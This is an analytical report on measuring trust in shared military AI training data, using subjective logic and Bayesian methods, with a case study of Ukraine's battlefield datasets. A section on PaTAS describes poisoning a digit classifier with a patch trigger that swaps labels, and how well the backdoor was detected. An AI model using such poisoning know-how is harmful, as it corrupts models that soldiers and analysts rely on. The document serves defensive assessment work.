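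The most familiar rule is a weighted checklist, in which an assessor scores each area from 0 to 5 and takes a weighted average. Suppose the ally scores 5 for labelling, 5 for governance and 0 for server security. With equal weights the average is an acceptable-sounding 3.3, but careful labelling doesn't make the labels trustworthy if any intruder can overwrite them on the server.

Changing the weights doesn't stop good scores elsewhere from offsetting a security failure. Even if security counts for half the total, the average is still 2.5. The 110-point score that American defence contractors report has the same flaw, because one unmet requirement lowers the score by at most five points, however much damage it allows.

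The assessor could use the lowest score instead of the average. The ally would then get a 0, but a producer with one weak stage would get the same result as a producer with ten weak stages.

Probabilities handle this better. If the footage is intact only when every stage was sound, the assessor multiplies the probabilities that each stage was sound. For three stages at 0.9 each, the probability that the footage is intact is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. Each stage would need about 0.965 to reach 0.9 overall.

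Multiplying assumes that failures at different stages are unrelated. If the three failures always happened together, the overall chance of no failure would be 0.9, and if no two ever coincided, it would be 0.7. Therefore, 0.73 is too high by at most 0.03.

A bigger difficulty is that a probability does not show how much evidence supports it. An assessor might give 0.5 to a dataset with plenty of evidence on both sides, and to one from a completely unknown source. The army should treat those two datasets differently.

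### Opinions that show what is unknown

Subjective logic, which Audun Jøsang introduced in 1997, replaces the single probability with an opinion made up of belief (b), disbelief (d) and uncertainty (u), which add up to 1. For the footage, belief reflects the evidence that it is intact, disbelief reflects the evidence that it is not, and uncertainty reflects how much evidence is missing.

An assessor with r favourable items of evidence and s unfavourable ones calculates the opinion like this:

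b = r/(r + s + W), d = s/(r + s + W), u = W/(r + s + W)

The number W controls how quickly evidence reduces uncertainty. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) explains that assessors typically set W to 2 for a claim that is either true or false. With a higher W, they need more evidence to become equally certain.

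To turn an opinion into a probability, the assessor also needs a base rate (a), the probability they would give the claim before seeing any specific evidence. The projected probability is:

P = b + a·u

The base rate therefore matters most when there is little evidence. With W = 2 and a base rate of 0.5, these four sources show the difference between a bad record and no record.

| Source | Favourable, unfavourable | Opinion (b, d, u) | Projected probability |
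|---|---|---|---|
| Good record | 8, 0 | (0.80, 0, 0.20) | 0.90 |
| Poor record | 1, 7 | (0.10, 0.70, 0.20) | 0.20 |
| Mixed record | 9, 9 | (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) | 0.50 |
| Unknown uploader | 0, 0 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.50 |

The unknown uploader and the mixed source have the same probability, but one more favourable item would raise the uploader's to 0.67 and the mixed source's only to 0.52. The army is therefore likely to learn much more from further testing of the uploader than of the mixed source. The opinions also avoid the problem with the Admiralty code's grade F, which readers tend to misread as meaning an average source.

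### Discounting and fusion

The army often hears about the footage from someone else, such as an auditor, whom it may not fully trust. Discounting weakens the auditor's opinion accordingly. If the army's trust in the auditor is (b₁, d₁, u₁) and the auditor's opinion of the footage is (b₂, d₂, u₂), the army's discounted opinion is:

b = b₁·b₂, d = b₁·d₂, u = d₁ + u₁ + b₁·u₂

Under this rule, distrust of the auditor becomes uncertainty about the footage. A report from a known liar becomes (0, 0, 1), regardless of its content. This is sensible because a liar's praise for the footage does not show that the footage is corrupt.

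Fusion combines two opinions about the same claim. Cumulative fusion is for sources with separate evidence:

b = (b₁·u₂ + b₂·u₁)/(u₁ + u₂ − u₁·u₂), u = u₁·u₂/(u₁ + u₂ − u₁·u₂)

Averaging fusion is for sources that rely on the same evidence:

b = (b₁·u₂ + b₂·u₁)/(u₁ + u₂), u = 2·u₁·u₂/(u₁ + u₂)

In both cases, the formula for disbelief is the same as for belief, with d in place of b. *Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic* (van der Heijden, Kopp and Kargl, 2018) describes cumulative fusion as adding the two sources' evidence and averaging fusion as taking the mean.

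Civilian engineers face a similar problem when a car receives data from equipment it does not control. *A Subjective-Logic-based Reliability Estimation Mechanism for Cooperative Information* (2019) proposes four tests that an intelligent vehicle could run on information from roadside units and uses subjective logic to estimate how reliable that information is.

Some claims depend on several others all being true. For example, the delivered classifier is intact only if the footage, the downloaded model and the contractor's work are all intact. Herd and colleagues handle such cases with subjective logic's version of multiplication, in which projected probabilities multiply in the ordinary way. If the projected probability of being intact is 0.83 for the footage and 0.95 for each of the other two, it is 0.75 for the classifier.

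### The ally's footage in numbers

Suppose the ally's auditor reports nine findings about the footage, eight favourable and one unfavourable. With W = 2, the auditor's opinion is (8/11, 1/11, 2/11), or (0.727, 0.091, 0.182).

The army has checked six of this auditor's earlier findings, and all six were correct. That gives a trust opinion of (6/8, 0, 2/8), or (0.75, 0, 0.25). Discounting the report gives:

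- belief: 0.75 × 0.727 = 0.545
- disbelief: 0.75 × 0.091 = 0.068
- uncertainty: 0 + 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.182 = 0.386

The army has also run three tests, all with favourable results, so its own opinion is (3/5, 0, 2/5), or (0.6, 0, 0.4). The table shows the effect of each step at a base rate of 0.5.

| Opinion about the footage | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Projected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
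| Auditor's report | 0.727 | 0.091 | 0.182 | 0.82 |
| Report after discounting | 0.545 | 0.068 | 0.386 | 0.74 |
| Army's own tests | 0.600 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.80 |
| Both, by cumulative fusion | 0.712 | 0.043 | 0.245 | 0.83 |
| Both, by averaging fusion | 0.572 | 0.035 | 0.393 | 0.77 |

Discounting reduces the auditor's eight favourable findings to the equivalent of about 2.8, slightly fewer than the army's own three.

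If the auditor and the army worked separately, cumulative fusion is appropriate and gives 0.83. If both relied on the same scanner, they share its blind spots, so averaging is appropriate and gives 0.77. This is lower than the result from the army's own tests alone, because averaging mixes that result with a weaker opinion instead of adding to it.

If the two sets of evidence overlap only partly, the army should ask the auditor which tools and frames it used for each finding, count any duplicated result once, and add the rest. It can't do this if the auditor sends only a final score.

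The army should also keep the separate opinions after fusing them. If it later learns that the auditor was a fraud, it can remove the auditor's opinion and keep its own. *Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs* (2007) gives formulas for recovering the rest when only the fused opinion and one of its parts survive.

### When to accept

The confidence needed to accept the footage depends on what is at stake. Suppose using intact footage brings a benefit B and using corrupt footage causes a loss L, both relative to refusing it. If the footage has a probability p of being intact, the expected gain from accepting it is p·B − (1 − p)·L, which is positive when p is greater than L/(L + B).

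If the loss is four times the benefit, the confidence threshold is 4/5, or 0.80. The footage passes at 0.83 but fails at 0.77. The decision therefore depends on whether the auditor's evidence was independent of the army's, which nobody can learn from the footage.

The base rate can change the decision too.

| Base rate | Cumulative fusion | Averaging fusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
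| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

Independence changes the result only when the base rate is between about 0.36 and 0.58. With or without it, the footage fails at a base rate of 0.3 and passes at 0.7. An army that usually receives sound data from this ally could argue for a higher base rate, but it must not then count the same good record again as evidence.

The bar rises quickly as the possible loss grows. With no unfavourable evidence and a base rate of 0.5, the army would need this many favourable items to reach it:

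| Loss compared with benefit | Bar | Favourable items needed |
|---|---|---|
| Twice | 0.67 | 1 |
| 4 times | 0.80 | 3 |
| 19 times | 0.95 | 18 |
| 99 times | 0.99 | 98 |

A classifier that helps analysts sort archived images might belong in the first row, and one that proposes targets might belong in the last. Few armies could assemble 98 separate favourable findings about one dataset, so most would need much stronger evidence or a less dangerous use.

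The army has options besides accepting or refusing the footage. If an analyst confirms every "civilian car" label before anyone relies on it, the loss might fall to three times the benefit. The bar would then be 0.75, and the footage would pass even at 0.77. The army could also run another independent test. Starting from the averaged opinion, a favourable result would raise the probability to 0.81, and an unfavourable one would lower it to 0.64. With the bar at 0.80, the army would accept the footage after a favourable result and refuse it after an unfavourable one, so the test is worth running if it is cheap.

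### Coalition-trust studies

The US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence funded research at the University of Aberdeen into how to weigh information from imperfect sources. In its running example, a military analyst has to rely on sensors with a history of failures to find out whether an area contains a certain type of weapon.

Cerutti, Toniolo and colleagues (2013) argue in *Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment* that the standard discounting rule mishandles distrust. Suppose the analyst's opinion of a sensor is (0.75, 0.10, 0.15), and the sensor reports with complete certainty that the weapon is there. The standard rule gives (0.75, 0, 0.25), which turns the analyst's distrust into uncertainty. Cerutti and colleagues think the result should equal the analyst's opinion of the sensor, with the 0.10 of disbelief intact, and they designed several new rules that work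 this way.

They compared the rules in a simulation of 50 agents, each with a randomly chosen probability of telling the truth. Agents first questioned their neighbours between 2 and 29 times about a fact that everyone knew, and formed opinions of them from the number of true and false answers. One agent then explored the network, asking others about agents it had never met. They ran 12,500 explorations and compared the explorer's opinions with the agents' actual truthfulness.

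In a statistical ranking of the results, the best new rule beat the standard one by about 5 per cent on error in the projected probability and by 56 per cent on another measure. These percentages do not measure how much the errors shrank. The typical error in the projected probability was 0.141 with the new rule and 0.144 with the standard one. The other new rules did slightly worse than the standard one.

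The second measure compares whole opinions, and the typical distance from the truth fell from 0.585 to 0.415. But the simulation defined the true opinion as one with no uncertainty, so this measure favours rules that leave less uncertainty. When a decision depends on the projected probability, the army has little reason to give up the standard rule.

The size of the errors matters more to the army than the choice of rule. A typical error of 0.14 is more than twice the gap between 0.83 and 0.77. The simulated agents also had an advantage over the army, because they could recognise a false answer during the first phase.

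A companion study, *Context-dependent Trust Decisions with Subjective Logic* (Cerutti, Toniolo and colleagues, 2013), separates a source's record from the circumstances of a particular report. If a sensor has just had maintenance, the analyst can rely on its record. If its failures usually follow sandstorms and there has just been one, the analyst should disbelieve the report. If the sensor is in enemy-controlled territory, the enemy may be deceiving it, so the analyst should treat the report as completely uncertain.

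Likewise, if an enemy may have had access to the auditor's computers, the auditor's six correct findings from earlier years no longer show that its report is reliable, and the report becomes (0, 0, 1). Cumulative fusion then leaves only the result of the army's own tests, which is exactly 0.80 for the footage. The study does not explain how to calculate confidence in the circumstances, so the army would have to judge that for itself.

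### Carrying trust through a neural network

*PaTAS* (Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that tries to derive an opinion about a classifier from an opinion about the footage used to train it. The system runs alongside a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units called neurons, and records an opinion on whether reliable evidence supports each input, weight and output. It does not change the network's answers.

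When the network multiplies an input by a weight, PaTAS discounts the opinion about the input by the opinion about the weight. When a neuron adds up its inputs, PaTAS fuses the opinions about them by averaging. It does not use cumulative fusion here because that would count a neuron's hundreds of inputs as independent pieces of evidence and make the resulting opinion falsely certain.

The opinion about each weight starts at (0, 0, 1) and changes during training. At each step, the training program calculates how much to correct each weight. PaTAS counts small corrections as favourable evidence and large ones as unfavourable, and applies the formula above with W = 2. It then adjusts the result for how far the assessor trusts the training labels. The reasoning is that if trustworthy data keeps forcing large corrections to a weight, the data does not support the weight's value.

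In the experiment closest to the army's problem, the researchers poisoned a third of the images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, by adding a small patch and switching the labels of sixes and nines. The trained network misread 99 per cent of patched sixes but recognised 97.6 per cent of clean ones, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the backdoor. PaTAS gave clean sixes a trust score (its belief value) of only 0.503, compared with 0.884 for clean threes.

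Patched sixes also scored 0.503. The score therefore indicated a problem with how the network had learned sixes, but not which images contained the trigger. The researchers had also supplied PaTAS with information the army would not have about which pixels and labels were corrupt.

The researchers then replaced this inside knowledge with estimates of how closely each image's pixels matched the training data. The two digits still differed, at 0.499 and 0.780, and the estimates separated patched images from clean ones perfectly. However, this test required a clean set of images for comparison. When they based the estimates on the poisoned training set instead, the detection scores fell to 0.73 and 0.67 for the two digits, where guessing would score 0.5.

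Another experiment tested whether PaTAS could detect wrong labels without any test images. The researchers changed a growing share of the labels at random and gave PaTAS no information about which ones.

| Labels changed | Accuracy | Trust score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9% | 0.998 |
| 10% | 94.7% | 0.682 |
| 30% | 93.7% | 0.682 |
| 50% | 82.8% | 0.681 |

Trust dropped sharply when 10 per cent of the labels were corrupted and then stayed level as the share rose, so the score can show that labels are corrupt but not how many. The researchers explain that at 10 per cent, nearly every batch of 128 images already contains a wrong label. With 200 doctored frames in a million, only about one batch in 40 would contain any, and the researchers did not test whether the score detects corruption at such low levels.

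PaTAS also needs opinions that it cannot produce itself. Ouattara and colleagues suggest basing them on the data's provenance or estimating them from the data, for example from how often labellers agree. If neither is possible, the assessor enters (0, 0, 1). The opinion about the footage in the worked case could be such an input, but any mistake in it would carry through to the classifier.

The trust score is sensitive to those inputs. In a test on breast cancer data, it was 0.28 when the researchers marked the data as completely uncertain. It fell to 0.11 when they replaced half of the uncertainty with equal amounts of belief and disbelief, although the data was the same. Lowering the threshold for a large correction from 0.1 to 0.01 also reduced the score for fully trusted data from 0.88 to 0.62. The researchers therefore advise users to measure a healthy model of the same design first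 and look for a drop from its score.

Drone footage would be harder for PaTAS than handwritten digits. The pixel-based estimates work when every image has the same layout, with the digit in the middle and a blank border, but on photographs of traffic signs they scored 0.545, barely better than guessing. PaTAS can also slow training from about 2,200 steps a second to about seven, although users can instead run it on saved records after training. It is a promising way to connect an assessment of data to an assessment of a model, but the army could not yet rely on it to clear the classifier.

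### Bayesian networks

The main alternative to subjective logic is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect causes to effects and each effect has a table of probabilities. For the footage, arrows might run from "disloyal analyst" and "intruder on the server" to "labels altered", and from "labels altered" to each test result.

The main strength of a Bayesian network is that it can represent shared evidence directly. Suppose a scanner misses 20 per cent of corrupt datasets and never flags a sound one, and the chance that the footage is sound starts at 0.5. One clean result raises the odds that it is sound to five to one, or a probability of 0.83. A clean result from a second, independent scanner of the same quality raises them to 25 to one, or 0.96. If the second result instead comes from running the same scanner on the same files, the network does not count it as new evidence,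 and the probability stays at 0.83.

Someone has to supply every probability in a Bayesian model. An effect with four yes-or-no causes needs 16, one for each combination of causes. Some of them, such as how often an intruder who reaches the server alters labels, are unknown. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (Song and Barber, 2026) notes that Bayesian trust models cope well with sparse or noisy data but require starting probabilities and can take a lot of computing. If an assessor guesses 0.3 for lack of anything better, the result looks precise and doesn't show that it relies on a guess.

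The two methods can work together. Herd and colleagues attach opinions to the links in an argument as well as to the evidence. They give each link one opinion about the conclusion if the evidence holds and another if it does not. In their example, each link had a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05 when its evidence held. Even when the evidence was certain, belief in the final claim was only 0.86, because small doubts accumulated along the links and one supporting claim had no evidence. For the army, proof of double labelling should therefore not count as equally strong proof that the footage is intact.

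The army could reasonably use a small Bayesian network where it has measured error rates, as it may for its own scanners, and subjective logic for evidence such as audits and records.

### Objections to the numbers

Dezert, Tchamova and colleagues (2014), in *Can we trust subjective logic for information fusion?*, argue that the fusion rule gives too little weight to agreement between sources. They also found that publications on subjective logic had used inconsistent formulas to connect opinions with probability distributions, and concluded that they could not recommend subjective logic for combining information.

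The first criticism depends on how much agreement between sources should raise belief. Suppose two sources each have eight favourable items and no unfavourable ones, so each opinion is (0.8, 0, 0.2). Cumulative fusion gives a belief of 0.89, the same as a single source with 16 favourable items. Dempster's rule, an older method that credits agreement directly, gives 0.96, the same as a single source with 48. When the evidence consists of separate findings, 16 is the more natural answer.

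Van der Heijden and colleagues respond to the criticism about inconsistent formulas by saying that Jøsang's 2016 book settled on a single clear one, though they still advise taking the critics seriously. Their worked example shows that the choice of rule matters, since combining the same three opinions in six ways gave projected probabilities from 0.67 to 0.78.

Counting evidence also suits repeated events, such as a sensor's successes and failures, better than a single fact, such as whether the footage is intact. For single facts, van der Heijden and colleagues recommend fusing all the evidence first and then shifting as much of the result as possible into uncertainty without changing the projected probability. The army's opinion would become (0.669, 0, 0.331), and its projected probability would stay at 0.83. The decision would be the same, but the opinion would reflect more accurately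 how much the army does not know.

A more practical complaint is that the weights are arbitrary. *CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed that estimates how far people trust an AI system, gives a weight of 0.7 to their behaviour and 0.3 to what they say about themselves. It then squares both weights and rescales them to about 0.84 and 0.16. Without the squaring, what people say would count for almost twice as much.

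W = 2 is a convention too. If the army used W = 1 throughout the worked case, cumulative fusion would give 0.88, and with W = 4 it would give 0.76, below the bar. Defenders can answer that an official who reads the same file and decides by instinct is also weighing the evidence, and that with written weights a colleague can at least see the choice and test others. This is a fair reply only if the army fixes the weights before it sees the evidence. Otherwise, an official who wants to use the footage can adjust W until it passes.

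Critics can also say that a figure such as 0.834 is more precise than the evidence justifies. The army can reduce this problem by reporting a range. Dezert and colleagues point out that an opinion is equivalent to an interval from the belief to 1 minus the disbelief. For the footage, cumulative fusion gives 0.71 to 0.96, and averaging gives 0.57 to 0.97. Both intervals include the bar of 0.80, so a commander can see that the evidence does not settle the question.

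The most serious objection is that items of evidence are not equally important. The formula gives a tidy datasheet the same weight as a successful comparison with the original sensor files. It also lets a few favourable findings outweigh an unfavourable one. If the army finds a working trigger, it should refuse the footage no matter how many audits were good, so some findings need to be grounds for refusal outside the formula.

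Other findings can count for more or less than one item. A test's value depends on how often corrupt data would pass it. Starting from no evidence, a base rate of 0.5 and W = 2, a clean result from a test that catches half of corrupt datasets and never raises a false alarm is worth one favourable item. If the test catches 90 per cent, the result is worth nine items, and if it catches 10 per cent, about a ninth of one. The army can also use fractions to reduce the weight of old evidence.

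In the worked case, the army counted three favourable items, which assumes that its tests together would catch about 75 per cent of corrupt datasets. If its only test had been a random check of frames with a 22 per cent chance of including a poisoned one, that test would be worth about 0.28 of an item, and the combined figure would fall from 0.83 to 0.75. The combined figure therefore depends as much on the weight given to the army's own tests as on the auditor's independence.

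Unequal weights take more work to set, and few people use even the simple version. Herd and colleagues say that adoption of such methods in practice is still weak, and cite a study in which the main concern was extra effort combined with poor guidance.

### What would calibrate the measure

If a measure is well calibrated, about 80 per cent of the datasets it scores at 0.8 are intact. Checking this requires many datasets whose true condition is known, and armies rarely learn this about the data they receive.

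An army could create such cases by having one team prepare several hundred deliveries, corrupt some of them and include realistic records with each. Other teams would then assess the deliveries without knowing which were corrupt. The exercise should include the auditors as well as the scanners, since the worked case depends on both.

The results would replace guessed weights with measured ones. If complete double-labelling records come with 90 of 100 intact deliveries and 60 of 100 corrupt ones, they are 1.5 times as common among intact deliveries and count as half a favourable item. Incomplete records are then four times as common among corrupt deliveries and count as three unfavourable items. An equal-weight checklist would give both findings the same weight.

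The exercise would also show how often two tests miss the same corrupted deliveries. If the army's scanner and the auditor's usually miss the same ones, assessors should treat them as one source of evidence, even if different companies made them.

Small trials would not be enough. If 100 deliveries each receive a figure of 0.8, the share that are intact could range from about 72 to 88 per cent by chance alone. To tell a true rate of 83 per cent from one of 77 per cent, the army would need about 400 deliveries with similar figures.

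To estimate the base rate of corruption, the army would have to choose real deliveries at random and examine them in far more depth than usual, by going back to the original sensor files and relabelling them. It cannot use planted corruption for this, because it decides how much to plant. If it examined 50 real deliveries this way and found nothing wrong, the true rate would probably be below about 6 per cent, but only for the kinds of corruption that such an examination can reveal.

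The team that corrupts the test deliveries should know how the measure works, because a real attacker may study it too, like the simulated attacker who defeated Khilar's backdoor test. If the weights came only from careless attacks, the army would be too confident in its defenses against a careful attack.

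## Verifying partner and open-source data during a war

An army needs outside data most urgently in a war, when it has the least time to check the data and an enemy has the strongest reason to corrupt it. The best public example is Ukraine, whose forces have filmed more than four years of combat since Russia's full-scale invasion and whose government now lets allied countries train AI on the footage.

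### How Ukraine shares its battlefield data

Ukraine first gave access to its own companies. In January 2026 it launched the Brave1 Dataroom, a secure platform run by the government-backed technology group Brave1 and built with software from the American company Palantir. It holds ordinary and thermal images of enemy drones, including the Shahed type that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom* says that service members collected the material and that developers must pass a security check to use it. Gosselin-Malo (2026), in *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*, reports that Ukraine admitted only its own industry, mainly because the data was sensitive. By June, more than 100 Ukrainian companies had access, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies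 are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

A second platform, Avengers Labs (or Avengers AI Labs), covers both ground and air targets. *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, describes 5 million annotated frames showing tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. Most of the frames come from DELTA, the system Ukrainian forces use to follow and manage the battle. The team behind DELTA also built Avengers Labs.

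The Ukrainian cabinet opened this kind of training to partners on 12 March as an experimental project, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Cabinet launches project providing access to battlefield data* (2026). Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* that Ukraine announced a partnership in April that would give German partners information from DELTA and other military systems. The two governments have disclosed little else about it and have not said whether German companies would use Avengers Labs or receive data some other way.

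Britain signed its agreement in Kyiv on 24 August. In *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office presented Britain as the first international partner to get access to Avengers Labs. A month later, the British defence ministry invited up to 12 companies to propose uses for the platform, especially in drones that must keep working without reliable communications or satellite navigation. *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the companies will work inside a secure perimeter and cannot download the dataset. They will get access only after Ukraine finishes its export-control checks, according to YAC News' *British defence firms get access to Ukraine's Avengers Labs* (2026).

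The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine announced in *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (2026) that Denmark joined on 18 November. Danish users will also work in a protected environment without direct access to the data, according to h.ua's *Україна та Данія домовилися про співпрацю у сфері ШІ для оборони* (2026).

Britain may want the data for work that demands strong evidence of integrity. A defence source told Janes (2026) in August that Britain was considering the data "for decision support and target identification functions".

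### What a British company can inspect

The public statements explain fairly well where the frames come from, but say almost nothing about who labels or checks them.

| Subject | What the governments have said | What they appear not to have said |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Thousands of daylight cameras and infrared sensors record the data, and most of it comes through DELTA | Which units supplied it, and who decides which frames to keep |
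| Labelling | The frames are annotated | Who labels them, how many people label each frame, and how much of the work software does |
| Checking | Nothing specific | The error rate, and whether anyone outside the ministry has audited the labels |
| Changes | Ukraine anonymises the data, delays its release and keeps adding to it | What anonymisation removes, and whether old versions and original files survive |
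| Access | Companies train models inside the platform | Whether they can view single frames, run their own scanners or keep to a fixed version |

In *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield*, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine promises that companies can work with "annotated photo and video materials" and train models "without direct access to sensitive databases". A company might therefore see selected frames, or only its model's results. The British contracts may privately specify which.

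Nearly all the published safeguards protect Ukraine from its users. Ukrainian applicants must have no Russian owners or managers, no business in Russia and no sanctions against them. The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* calls for respect for each country's sovereignty over its data and for safeguards on data, intellectual property and exports. Keeping out companies with Russian ties also makes it harder for an enemy to tamper with the platform from inside. But none of these rules gives a British company evidence that the labels are right.

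Anonymisation can remove evidence needed to verify data. If it deletes the unit, place and time of each clip, the company can't check the shadows against the time of day or compare one unit's labels with another's. Ukraine has a good reason to delete these details, because an enemy who learned them could find the soldiers who recorded the clips.

Keeping the data on one platform helps protect its integrity because there is a single master copy to guard and the host can log everyone who accesses it. But a company that cannot download the frames cannot keep its own hashes of them or rescan them when a better scanner appears. It also trains its model on machines that someone else controls, and whoever controls training can carry out attacks that are not possible through planted images alone.

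RBC-Ukraine's *Britain to test drone AI on Ukraine's Avengers Labs platform* reports that three developments tested on the platform are already in use on the battlefield, so trained models must be able to leave it in some form. A British company could therefore test its finished model at home, on images that Ukraine has never seen.

Ukraine's own reliance on the dataset is one of the best reasons to trust it. More than 30 Ukrainian companies use the platform, and a detection system trained on the data processes over 100,000 drone video streams a month. If Ukraine poisoned the frames, it would endanger its own soldiers first. This reasoning holds only if foreign users get the same frames as Ukrainian ones, which the host could show by publishing a hash of each version. It also doesn't rule out poisoning by a Russian intruder, who would want to harm both Ukrainian and foreign users.

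### Decoys and false signals

An enemy can corrupt footage by changing what is in front of the camera, without touching a computer. In 2022, Ukraine built wooden copies of American rocket launchers, and the *Washington Post* reported that the decoys had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks. If Russian analysts labelled drone footage of the decoys as real launchers, they added mislabelled examples to their own training data.

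Some deception may be aimed at software. Russian crews have laid car tyres on the wings of parked bombers. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer-vision models struggle to recognise an aircraft with tyres on its wings.

Hashes, access logs and vetted staff don't help here, because nobody changes the file after the camera records it. The army should therefore assess separately whether the footage is unaltered and whether the labels match what was there. If the probability is 0.83 that the footage is unaltered and 0.90 that the labels are correct, and the two are independent, the probability that both are true is about 0.75.

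False radio signals can corrupt the record of where something happened. In June 2021, faked tracks in public ship-tracking data showed the British destroyer HMS *Defender* and a Dutch frigate approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while webcams showed both ships still in port in Odesa.

Jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation also weaken one of the army's better tests for faked footage, which compares the terrain in a clip with its recorded position. Suppose the two disagree in 90 per cent of faked clips and, in peacetime, in only 1 per cent of genuine ones. A mismatch is then 90 times as common among fakes and is strong evidence of tampering. If enemy jamming raises the rate among genuine clips to 30 per cent, a mismatch is only three times as common among fakes and is much weaker evidence. An army that kept its peacetime rule of rejecting mismatched clips would discard much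 good footage.

Britain's Defence and Security Accelerator says in *Autonomous Sensor Management and Sensor Counter Deception Phase 2* (2025) that current methods for combining sensor data cannot handle deliberate deception, because their designers mostly built them for benign settings. It offered up to £1 million for one or two projects to manage and combine sensors in ways that detect deception. The projects only have to produce a demonstration by the end of 2027.

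### Targets that nobody can visit

In peacetime, an army can drive to a test range to check whether the object in a picture was a tank, but in war it often cannot check in person because the object is behind enemy lines.

Wartime counts of destroyed equipment can be very wrong. During its 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, NATO said it had destroyed about 120 Serbian tanks, and it later reduced the figure to 93. *Newsweek* reported in 2000 that US Air Force investigators who searched the area by helicopter and on foot had found 14. That figure may be too low, because Serbian forces had time to remove wrecks, but investigators could not have made even this check while the bombing continued.

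Ukraine's most prominent performance figure has the same problem. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine states that its AI detects 70 per cent of all enemy targets in real time, but does not explain how it counts the targets that nobody found. Suppose a set of videos shows 1,000 vehicles and human analysts spot 800. If the AI finds 560 of those 800 and none of the other 200, it scores 70 per cent against the analysts' count but has found only 56 per cent of the vehicles.

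If the first analysts mistook a good decoy for a tank, a second team relabelling the same images will probably make the same mistake, so the army should not count the two teams' agreement as evidence of what was in the field.

Some ground truth arrives late. Troops may advance and find a wreck, or a prisoner may describe where his unit put its decoys. The army should save frames with uncertain labels so that it can correct the labels later.

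### Secrecy, captured devices and an ally's interests

Allies often share a conclusion without revealing its source. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States circulated almost 100 reports from an Iraqi informant, codenamed Curveball, who had made up a story about mobile factories for biological weapons. German intelligence handled him and refused to let the Americans question him directly. The Germans had doubts about him, but the American analysts who relied on his reports could not easily find out why.

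A hidden source lowers belief in a report further because the army must rely on the auditor's trust in the source as well as its own trust in the auditor. In the worked case, the army trusted its ally's auditor with a belief of 0.75, which reduced belief in the auditor's favourable report from 0.73 to 0.55. If the auditor had not examined the footage and was passing on the findings of a secret unit, which it trusted with a belief of 0.80, belief in the report would fall to 0.44 and uncertainty would rise to 0.51.

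An enemy may also capture the people or equipment that produce the data. In August 2023, Ukraine's security service said that Russian military intelligence had captured Ukrainian tablets on the battlefield and planned to use them to spread malware through the army's networks. In December 2022, Ukraine's computer emergency team had reported an attempt to infect DELTA users with malware sent from a defence ministry employee's hijacked email account. The reports show that Russia has attacked DELTA and the kind of devices on which the Avengers dataset depends, though neither describes altered footage.

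When the enemy captures a device, the army should stop relying on custody records for anything that passed through it after it was last known to be safe. This requires knowing which frames came from the device. An anonymised dataset could still allow this if the host gave each unit a random code, such as U-417, and told users which codes to distrust. The codes would make the dataset somewhat less anonymous, since a reader might identify U-417 from the kind of vehicles and landscape it films.

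Incentives can bias how even an honest ally interprets what it sees. Ukraine gives its drone units points for strikes they can prove on video, and the units spend the points on equipment. In 2025, a destroyed tank was worth 40 points and a damaged one 20, so a crew had a reason to report a damaged tank as destroyed. Officials check the videos before they award the points, which may make these records more accurate than most. The ministry has not said whether the officials' judgments become labels in Avengers Labs.

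Governments face such pressures too. When a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów in November 2022, President Zelensky insisted that it was not Ukrainian. Poland and NATO concluded that it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile. Even if a source is usually truthful, its statements deserve less weight when they protect it than when they embarrass it.

An ally can also stop sharing data, as the United States did in March 2025 when it suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week. The satellite company Maxar also cut off Ukrainian users of a US government imagery service. Selective sharing, such as holding back every frame of one secret vehicle, is as hard to notice as deletion by an insider. The army should therefore ask which categories a partner has left out, even if the partner will not explain why.

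### Feeds that share an origin

Germany, Britain and Denmark may all train models on Ukrainian footage, and most of the Avengers frames come through DELTA. If all three countries' models identify the same shape as a rocket launcher, they may have learned the same mistake from the same frames.

Suppose three countries each run three tests on the footage, all with favourable results, and each concludes that the probability it is intact is 0.80. If they ran the same tests on the same frames, the combined probability is still 0.80, but an analyst who counted the nine results as separate evidence would get 0.91. If the threshold for use is 0.90, that mistake would put the footage into service.

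The Brave1 Dataroom and Avengers Labs may overlap as well. Both contain images of Shahed-type drones, and the defence ministry helped create both. A company that used one to check the other would first need to know whether their images came from the same cameras. The ministry could answer that without revealing where the cameras were.

### Fabricated images and propaganda in open sources

Armies also collect images of the war from social media, where they have no partner to question. In June 2025, during fighting between Israel and Iran, BBC Verify found that the three most-viewed fake videos had more than 100 million views combined. A program that collects the most widely shared images of a strike may therefore collect fakes before real ones.

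People are poor at spotting AI-generated images. In a study that Microsoft's AI for Good Lab reported in 2025, more than 12,500 people tried to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones and were right 62 per cent of the time. They did worst with landscapes, which matters when judging a picture of a burning village. If people are equally accurate on real and generated pictures, one person's judgement that a picture is real multiplies the odds that it is real by about 1.6. That counts as about 0.6 of a favourable item. Trained analysts may do better, but the army should test this before assuming it.

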